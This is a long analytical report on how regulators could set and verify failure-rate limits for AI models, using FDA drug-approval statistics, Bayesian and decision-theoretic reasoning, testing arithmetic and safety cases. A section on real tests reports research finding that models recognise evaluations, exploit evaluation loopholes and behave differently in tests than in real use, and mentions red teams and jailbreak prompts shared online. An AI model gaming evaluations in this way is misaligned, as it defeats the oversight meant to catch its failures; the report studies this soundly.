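In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of vaccines and biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's new default for approval. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA already did it often, especially for cancer drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argued that requiring two trials made sense when scientists understood less about how drugs work. They put the cost of one pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and noted that repeating a trial does not help if the control group gets an outdated treatment. The agency may still ask for two trials, for example if a drug's mechanism is vague.

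In June, the FDA followed with a draft guideline, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It ties the significance level to how likely scientists thought the drug was to work before they ran the trial. If they understand the disease and the drug poorly, 2.5 percent may be too lenient for a single trial. For a deadly or rare disease with no good treatment, the agency may accept a higher level. A company that proposes one should consider the consequences of both false positives and false negatives.

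In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests that the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. A company would still have to prove that its drug works.

The policy is not yet settled. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026), comments on the draft closed on 22 September, and both officials have left their posts. The FDA has an acting commissioner (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026). The EMA's leaders argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The EMA has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling.

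*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials objected to how Makary and Prasad developed and announced the policy. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that the two men predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence. Since the statute did not change, their successors could restore the old default without asking Congress. An AI regulator under a similarly worded law would have the same freedom.

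### Probabilities in place of significance levels

A significance level limits how often a bad product passes. Decision-makers usually want to know a different probability, which is how likely a product that has passed is to be bad. Bayesian methods calculate this probability by combining the test data with a prior, which describes how likely each possibility was before the test.

In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on these methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The main trial's analysis included data from an earlier trial, and the agency approved the product in 2022.

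HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* lists three ways a company could define success under the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods. It could keep the conventional 2.5 percent error rate, require a high enough probability that the benefit exceeds a stated size, or weigh benefits against risks. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek say the major change is that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when the prior contains real information. The agency has not published a final version.

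The medicines committee could use the same method. If the filter does nothing, its model counts as unsafe and has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 test conversations without a failure. If the filter works, the chance is 74 percent. Suppose the model completes the test without a failure. If the committee had thought before the test that the filter was equally likely to work or do nothing, the probability that the model is unsafe is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.74), or about 6 percent. If it had thought there was only a 10 percent chance that the filter did nothing, the probability is now about 0.7 percent.

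A developer that trusts its own filter will prefer the second prior. Gelman and colleagues recommend that companies state the prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. In this example, the choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of more than eight.

### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

Decision theory can say whether 6 percent or 0.7 percent is low enough, provided that somebody puts a cost on each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *R* the cost of wrongly releasing an unsafe model and *D* the cost of wrongly delaying a safe one. Release has an expected cost of *pR*, and delay has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the better choice if *pR* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as

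*p* < *D* / (*D* + *R*)

If wrongful release is 99 times as bad as wrongful delay, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. The committee should then release the model if it started with the optimistic prior. If it started with even odds, it would need about 51,000 clean conversations instead of 30,000 before releasing it. The cut-off would rise to 10 percent if wrongful release were 9 times as bad, and fall to 0.1 percent if it were 999 times as bad.

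The cut-off also depends on whose costs the formula includes. Suppose the company would pay for only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe model but would bear the whole cost of a delay. Its ratio is then 9.9 to 1 and its cut-off is about 9 percent. Even if it initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it would release the model after the clean test. Its calculations would be correct, but the release would be against the public's interest.

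The rule leaves out a third option, testing more before deciding. Like cost-benefit analysis, it is also of little use for catastrophes. If one error is a million times as bad as the other, the cut-off would be about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies decision theory to drug trials. A wrongly approved drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them, and a wrongly rejected one leaves them without a treatment that works. The paper estimates the relative harm of these mistakes from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which measures the death and disability that each disease causes, and then looks for the trial design with the lowest expected harm.

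The best significance level varied greatly between diseases. It was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, according to a 2015 working-paper version of the study, and below 2.5 percent for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, the FDA's usual level is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. Someone with a terminal illness and no other treatment has little to lose from a drug that turns out to be useless. The 27.9 percent is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial, not the share of approved drugs that would be useless.

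In these calculations, both mistakes harm patients with the disease. Releasing an AI model early often endangers people other than those who gain from it, and statistics on the burden of disease cannot determine how to weigh one person's convenience against another's safety. A general-purpose model also has many uses, and its developer can apply a lenient standard to some of them only if it can block the others.

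Varying the standard from case to case gives the regulator more discretion, which it may use inconsistently. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. Some drugs won approval on a second review because officials reinterpreted the old evidence. If a regulator published its cost ratio, outsiders could check whether it treated similar products alike.

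### Whether an evaluator can stay out of the value judgement

The cost rule suggests that an evaluator should estimate the probability and a decision-maker should supply the costs. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can estimate a probability without making judgments about costs.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people would demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

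An evaluator who certifies an AI model as "safe" makes the same kind of judgement, perhaps without noticing. If Rudner is right, the decision-maker should tell the evaluator, before the test, how much proof to require. An evaluator without such instructions should at least state the standard they used.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable hypotheses are, not accept or reject them. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for treating animals but not for treating children, so no single standard of acceptance suits everyone who will use the finding. An evaluator who followed Jeffrey would report a 6 percent probability that the model is unsafe and avoid the word "safe". A hospital and a games company could then make different decisions from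 the same report.

Rudner had already answered this argument by saying that a scientist who reports a probability of 6 percent also accepts a hypothesis, namely that 6 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders can respond that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it.

Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000, arguing that values affect research long before anyone calculates a probability. Her example was research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Even a scientist who reports only probabilities first has to decide how to classify the doubtful cases. Counting them as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger goes unnoticed.

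People who grade AI transcripts also have to make this choice. Suppose three of the committee's 30,000 test answers are doubtful and the others are harmless. If the graders count the three as harmless, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they count them as failures, it is 2.6 in 10,000.

The evaluator could report both results and leave the choice to the committee. Gregor Betz defended this kind of approach in 2013, arguing that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their findings until no reasonable person would dispute them. That works well for one doubtful choice, but ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the result, more than any committee will read. For a complicated evaluation, it is more realistic for the decision-maker to say in advance which mistake the graders should try harder to avoid. The evaluator can then report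 the probability and list the choices that affected it most.

### Who loses when the test is inconclusive

In American law, who has to prove whether a pill is safe depends on whether it is sold as a drug or as a dietary supplement. The maker of a new drug must show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1994 law, supplements generally need no approval, and to remove one from sale, the government must prove that it is unsafe. In 1997 the FDA proposed restrictions on ephedra, a stimulant in slimming products, after reports of injuries and deaths. Doubts about the danger delayed a ban until 2004, though the same doubts would have kept a new drug off the market.

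The same test of an AI model can lead to opposite outcomes under these two rules. In the table, the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 conversations, the test has 30,000 conversations, and whichever side has the burden of proof must meet a 5 percent significance level.

| Failures in the test | Developer must prove the model meets the limit | Regulator must prove the model exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
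| 0 | Model on sale | Model on sale |
| 1 to 6 | Model blocked | Model on sale |
| 7 or more | Model blocked | Model withdrawn |

With two failures, for example, the best estimate is below the limit, but the true rate could easily be twice the limit.

Each rule makes one kind of mistake common. If the developer bears the burden of proof, a model that fails at a tenth of the limit has a 26 percent chance of being blocked. If the regulator bears it, a model that fails at twice the limit has a 61 percent chance of staying on sale. The significance level is the same in both columns, so a regulator that debates only the level may overlook the more important choice of who bears the burden.

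The burden of proof also affects how much testing people do. A drug company pays for trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. A supplement maker can sell its product without a trial, so it has little reason to pay for one that might reveal harm. An AI developer has the model, the usage records and the engineers, so it can usually produce evidence more cheaply than anyone else. This is a good reason to put the burden on the developer, though statutes on frontier AI can be written either way.

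### The harm done by waiting for proof

The best argument against demanding strict proof is that the delay harms people. In the medicines example, the pharmacists' advice line would give 40 dangerous doses a day if it handled all the questions, while the model would give 20 even if its filter did nothing. Another month of testing would therefore mean at least 600 more dangerous doses.

Regulators may overlook the harm of keeping a useful product from people because nobody blames them for it. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers can find the victims of a bad drug but not the people who die for lack of a good one, who lie in an "invisible graveyard". The FDA therefore has a reason to be more cautious than patients would want. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure after a widely reported accident.

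Supporters of strict proof can answer that waiting leads to deaths only if the product works, and nobody knows whether it does before the test. In the medicines example, we know about the 600 doses only because the example gives the failure rates of both services. When most candidates are useless, as in the first row of the table of invented drugs, early approval mainly gives people useless products. The argument about blame applies to regulators but not to a company judging its own model, because the company loses revenue every day it waits.

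The FDA's June draft notes that many people with life-threatening diseases will accept less certainty in return for earlier access, and the agency's rules have allowed for this since 1988. These patients choose to take a risk with their own bodies, but an AI company cannot get the same consent from everyone whom a cyberattack or a pandemic might harm.

Staged release avoids much of the conflict by letting a few people use the product while the developer gathers evidence. If the committee offered the model to 1 percent of its expected users, they would have 30,000 real conversations with it in 15 days. Even if the model failed as often as the limit allows, about three of those conversations would contain a dangerous dose, compared with about 300 if everyone had access. The company would have to check the conversations closely, because users may not notice a wrong dose. It must also be able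 to withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded a copy. A small first stage offers little protection if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

A regulator could demand more proof when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo. It might let a company sell a film-recommendation system until somebody proves that it does harm. For a model that advises on medicines, the company would have to prove safety, but could collect some of the evidence during a staged release. For a downloadable model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the company would have to provide all the proof before release.

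The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason for this extra caution in 1974. An irreversible decision removes the chance to act on what people learn later. A company that delays a model can still release it next month, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, since a patient may die before a treatment is approved. A sliding burden of proof has to count both kinds of loss. Someone other than the developer should decide which category a model belongs in, because the developer saves money if its model is placed in a lower one.

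## Testing a model against the limit

Whether a developer can meet its burden of proof with a test depends mostly on how low the limit is. Suppose the committee in the medicines example learns that many parents ask about doses for their children, and tightens its limit from 1 failure in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 100,000. It can still test a model against the new limit, but the test has to be ten times as large, and many models that are safe enough will fail it.

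### The rule of three

If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5 percent. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

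*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

At the 5 percent significance level, a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 test conversations without a dangerous dose, which is 3 divided by the limit. The 3 rises to 4.6 at the 1 percent level, where the committee would need 460,000 such conversations, and falls to 2.3 at the 10 percent level, where it would need 230,000.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a side effect that worries them has not appeared in any trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

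Thoroughness matters just as much when testing AI. If the committee's graders miss half of all dangerous answers, a test in which they find none bounds only the rate of dangerous answers they would catch. The bound on the rate of all dangerous answers is then 6/*n*, and the committee needs 600,000 conversations.

### How often a safe model fails

A model whose failure rate is a fraction *f* of the limit passes this test with a probability of 0.05^*f*. At half the limit, it passes only 22 percent of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, it passes 74 percent of the time, as in the committee's original test. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a model must fail about 28 times less often than the limit allows. These percentages are the same for every limit, as long as the test is just large enough to confirm that limit.

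In each row of the table, a model exactly at the limit of 1 in 100,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing. A developer therefore has to build a model much safer than the limit or run a larger test that tolerates some failures.

| Failures allowed | Test conversations | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
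| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 57% | Over 99% |
| 17 | 2.55 million | 90% | Over 99% |

Allowing one failure is a good choice for a developer that expects its model's failure rate to be a tenth of the limit. A developer whose model fails at half the limit needs more than eight times as many conversations as in the smallest test.

The larger tests are better, but a regulator may find them harder to defend in public. A newspaper could truthfully report that the regulator approved a model after it gave 17 dangerous doses in testing. A model that gave none in the smallest test would attract less attention, although the evidence for its safety is no stronger.

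### Retries

Developers usually train several versions of a model. Suppose a company makes ten versions, each of which fails at exactly the permitted rate, and tests each one separately. If each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The company can release that version and present the clean test as proof that it meets the limit, although it passed by chance.

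Retries help most when a model is close to the limit. A version that fails at twice the permitted rate has a 0.25 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is only 2.5 percent.

A company can get the same advantage with a single version by restarting the count after every failure. A model exactly at the limit will eventually complete 300,000 conversations in a row without a dangerous dose. On average this takes about 1.9 million conversations, including 19 failures that the company might not mention.

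Checking the results too often also weakens a gate. Suppose the company plans to pass the model if it has no failures after 300,000 conversations, no more than one after 474,000, or no more than two after 630,000. Used alone, each rule gives a model at the limit a 5 percent chance of passing. Trying all three in turn raises that chance to 9 percent.

The main remedy is to register the test in advance. The developer would tell an outside body which version it will test, where the questions come from, how many conversations it will run and how many failures it will allow. The developer would also have to report every test it starts, including those it abandons, so that the outside body can judge a single pass knowing that ten versions were tested.

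The regulator can also correct for the number of attempts by dividing the significance level among them. With ten planned attempts, each version gets a level of 0.5 percent and needs about 530,000 clean conversations. The chance that at least one of ten versions at the limit passes is then just under 5 percent. When statisticians check the results of one test repeatedly, they similarly make the pass mark stricter at each check so that the chances of passing a version at the limit add up to no more than 5 percent.

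A developer could object that the correction penalizes it for repairing its model. If version two fixes the fault that caused version one to fail, the earlier failure is weak evidence about version two. The objection is fair when the developer can explain the fault and the repair. But the developer should then test version two on fresh questions, because a model trained on the questions it failed may have learned to answer only those questions.

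### Why real tests are weaker than the formula

The rule of three is accurate enough for independent trials drawn at random from real use. AI tests fall short of these conditions in several ways that running more of the same test does not correct.

**Correlated prompts.** Testers rarely write 300,000 separate questions. They might write 3,000 and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If every rewording gave the same result as the original, the test would have only 3,000 independent trials, and its upper bound on the failure probability would be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit.

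The rewordings are usually only partly alike. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of rewordings per question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 100 rewordings and a correlation of 0.1, the 300,000 conversations count as about 27,500 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 9,000. The committee cannot estimate the correlation from a clean test, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster, so someone has to assume a value.

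A model can pass its test and still exceed the limit if real use differs from the test. If testers leave out 1 percent of real conversations, perhaps those in a language nobody on the team speaks, and the model fails in 1 of every 100 of those, its overall failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the limit, even if the model never fails in the other 99 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even with ordinary software, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A measured reliability therefore applies to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to use it to predict the program's reliability in another.

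Suppose that one prompt in a million reliably gets the model to explain how to poison someone. A random test of 300,000 prompts has a 74 percent chance of including none of these prompts. After release, one person may find a prompt that works and post it online, where thousands of people copy it. The failure rate then rises far above one in a million, even though the model hasn't changed.

Attackers also learn from refusals and try again. Randomly drawn prompts don't imitate this, so developers employ red teams, people who deliberately try to break the safeguards. A red team can find weaknesses that random testing would miss. However, its success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, and if it can't break the model, the probability of failure is still unknown.

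**Models that recognise tests.** The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

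In a study from OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked at long tasks in which AI agents come across warnings, restrictions or obstacles and have to decide how to respond. In this setting, all six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of the obvious fear that a model behaves well only while people are testing it.

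Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that the task was an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling the models the correct purpose of the evaluation substantially improved their performance, while telling them a wrong purpose substantially worsened it. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

A committee can't correct test results with a fixed allowance for models that recognise tests, because a test may understate one model's failure rate and overstate another's. Comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, can reveal the error, but a developer can't make that comparison before a new model's first release.

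### What engineers learned from flight software

Aviation engineers faced the limits of testing when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

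AI developers have an advantage over these engineers because they can run many short conversations at once. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control computers handle ten or more inputs a second.

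Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This checking is likely to be the medicines committee's main expense. If a pharmacologist needs two minutes per conversation, 300,000 conversations would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A grading model would be faster, but the committee would have to measure how many dangerous answers the model misses.

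Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove the need for long tests. Littlewood and Strigini examined test records for a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

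Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the most common faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also replace a fault with a worse one. They conclude that engineers can be confident in a repair only after the software has run for a long time without failing. By the same reasoning, a developer that retrains its AI model after a failure should restart its count of conversations without a failure.

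Littlewood and Strigini thought that even a limit as low as aviation's, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, was a reasonable requirement for a single system. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show that complex software met the limit.

Standards for safety-critical software have not fully resolved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety requirements, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

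### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Running a test prompt many times lets a developer estimate how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, while a single run shows only whether one answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of prompts grows, so a developer can use a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

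The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, the most dangerous 1 percent produce a harmful answer at least one time in 1,000, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent do so at least one time in 100. Between these two groups, −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln *p* falls by another third for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

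| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

If a developer asked each of the 1,000 prompts once, even the most dangerous prompt would probably not produce a harmful answer. But the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 prompts will include one that produces a harmful answer about one time in eight.

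Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. The prompts were requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across as many as 500,000 prompts. Forecasts based on 1,000 test prompts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

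The forecasts are accurate enough to help a developer decide which risks need attention, but their errors are large for a pass-or-fail test. When the forecast is 1 in 100,000, the true rate could easily be 1 in 10,000. A regulator that accepted such forecasts could require them to be at most a tenth of the limit, but some unsafe models would still pass.

The method also depends on the test prompts coming from the same source as the real ones. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not change their prompts in response to the model, and deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. They think the line could extend to billions of prompts, but they lacked the resources to check. They suggest updating the forecasts with real prompts after release, so the developer can see when the model is getting closer to a harmful output.

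### Scenario models and expert estimates

Extrapolation can forecast how often a model gives dangerous instructions but not whether somebody will use them. For that, analysts build a scenario model by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this approach, according to Jackson and colleagues. It combined fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, with event trees, which work forwards from a fault to its possible consequences.

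Take the earlier limit of a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model enables a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts might estimate that five groups a year seek the model's help, that each has a 10 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, that a group with the model's help has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon, and that it then has a 1 percent chance of using the weapon successfully. Multiplying these gives

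5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The model is exactly at the limit. But suppose each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the yearly risk could be as high as 1 in 370 or as low as 1 in 270,000. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical range would still be about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 67,000. An analyst who wanted the model to pass could find defensible estimates that put it below the limit.

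Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next. Groups skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may also be better at biology. If such groups have a 10 percent chance of making a weapon instead of 2 percent, the risk is five times as high. Analysts can represent this dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram that specifies how the probability of each event depends on others, and update it when new tests or incidents provide evidence.

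Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to identify what prevents developers from using such models routinely. They found no consensus on the best methods. Research on catastrophic AI risks has produced detailed scenarios but few ways to assign them probabilities. Well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts, and large Bayesian networks require many of them.

Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation of nuclear methods that places each risk in a broad band instead of giving a precise figure, and records the assumptions behind it. This is more honest than reporting 1 in 10,000 when the true risk could be 1 in 1,500, but if the band includes the limit, it cannot show whether the model meets that limit.

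Scenario models are still useful because they show which estimate matters most. In the example, halving the chance of defeating the safeguards halves the total risk, and the developer can test that step. The intentions of five unknown groups are much harder to study, so analysts have to rely on expert opinion to estimate them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The regulator judges the whole argument instead of a single test. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

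A developer whose model might help someone build a biological weapon could start by claiming that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. It might argue that the model cannot give a novice enough help to build one, and cite tests by biologists as evidence. If those tests are inconclusive, the developer has to rely on safeguards, with evidence from red teams and from monitoring after release. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

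A safety case shows outsiders which claims support its conclusion, so they can challenge specific claims. It can also combine kinds of evidence that no formula would add together. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining evidence could support a stricter limit than testing alone, but concluded that the gain was too small to demonstrate very high reliability.

The chance that a safety case is wrong can matter more than the risk it estimates. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk at 1 in a million, but reviewers see a 1 percent chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the yearly risk would be 1 in 100 given such a mistake, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the safety case. To justify a total close to 1 in a million, the reviewers would have to put the chance of a serious mistake at about 1 in 10,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that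 confident in an argument about a new technology.

People who write a safety case may also start by assuming the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer preparing a safety case for its own product has a financial reason to make the same assumption.

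### Which limits a test can confirm

Before adopting a limit, a regulator or company can divide 3 by the limit to find how much failure-free use would confirm that a model meets it. The table assumes that the medicines service has 200,000 conversations a day and that someone checks all of them.

| Limit | Failure-free use needed | How a developer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 30,000 conversations | A test before release |
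| 1 in 100,000 conversations | 300,000 conversations | A large test, or 150 days with 1% of users |
| 1 in 10 million conversations | 30 million conversations | 150 days of full release |
| 1 in 10,000 years of deployment | 30,000 years | No feasible test |

A gate can enforce the first two limits if the test resembles real use. A developer can confirm the third only after giving everyone access to the model. Confirming the last would take 30,000 years without an attack.

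If nobody can test whether a model meets a limit, the result depends on the judgement of whoever writes the risk estimate. In the biological weapons example, three modest changes to the estimates moved the risk from well above the limit to well below it. A regulator that sets such a limit but lets the developer choose those estimates is letting the developer decide whether its own model passes.

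## AI products whose limits regulators already set

Public bodies already help decide how often some AI products may fail, including systems that screen for eye disease, prescribe medicines and drive cars. Each does a narrow job and makes countable mistakes. Even so, in medicine, the companies proposed much of what the regulators approved. In driving, the British Parliament chose the standard itself but didn't include a numerical limit.

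### An AI that screens for eye disease

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the system decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

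The system can miss the disease or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the percentage of patients with the disease that it detects, and its specificity is the percentage of patients without the disease that it clears. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe designing their trial with advice from the FDA and funding from the company, IDx. Before the trial began, they set goals of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

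The statistical test was more lenient than those goals. It only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent, each at a significance level of 2.5 percent. The designers assumed the higher figures when they calculated how many patients to enrol.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, and 819 had results that could be fully analysed. Experts at an independent reading centre, using better photographs, found the disease in 198 of them, and IDx-DR detected 173 of those cases. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 81.8 to 91.2) and its specificity was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). Forty patients had no complete expert grading, but the system would have passed even if it had been wrong about all of them.

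The system would not have passed if the test had required proof of 85 percent sensitivity, because the confidence interval extends below that. A system with a true sensitivity of 87.2 percent would have needed a trial with about 2,600 diseased patients to have a 90 percent chance of proving it. The evidence therefore had to show only that the system missed fewer than one case in four. That is still a higher standard than ophthalmologists met in the earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, where they found only 33 to 73 percent of cases by examining patients' eyes directly.

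The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives two reasons for considering the risk from missed cases low: the system is accurate, and the disease progresses slowly enough for later screenings to catch what the first one missed. The second reason is weaker than it looks because the system will probably repeat its mistakes unless the disease has become more visible by the next visit. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the system gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. The application included no specific information on patients' views, so the company and the agency decided the acceptable miss rate between themselves.

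### How the FDA sets goals for medical AI now

The FDA did not turn the IDx-DR goals into a general rule. It requires companies to measure the sensitivity and specificity of later retinal software and to report confidence intervals, but the requirements include no minimum values and no error rate at which a device must come off the market. A company also needs a plan for judging which software changes are large enough to require a new application. However, if an unchanged device performed worse in clinics than in its trial, the FDA would have to rely on its general powers over unsafe devices.

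Goals therefore vary between similar products. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reports that a competing system, which the FDA cleared in 2022, had to exceed 82 percent sensitivity and 87 percent specificity. In one analysis, its specificity fell slightly short. According to Innolitics, the applicant argued that this posed no risk because the system would not miss sick patients, and the FDA still cleared it. The argument is reasonable on safety, but it makes the goal for false alarms look optional.

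Much of the standard comes from precedent. Shrestha (2025), a guide for companies based on 784 clearances of AI devices, suggests starting at 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity. It advises companies to justify their figures by citing the FDA's existing requirements and earlier devices. The FDA also cleared a 2022 update to IDx-DR as substantially equivalent to the previous version, using data from the original trial (Innolitics, *IDx-DR v2.3*). This spares the company a new trial, but the old data reveal little about how the update performs on patients unlike those in the original trial.

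A goal also means little without a definition of the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that when researchers tested IDx-DR in a Dutch diabetes programme, its sensitivity was 91 percent under one grading system and 68 percent under another. The American trial had to show that sensitivity was above 75 percent, and the second figure is below that.

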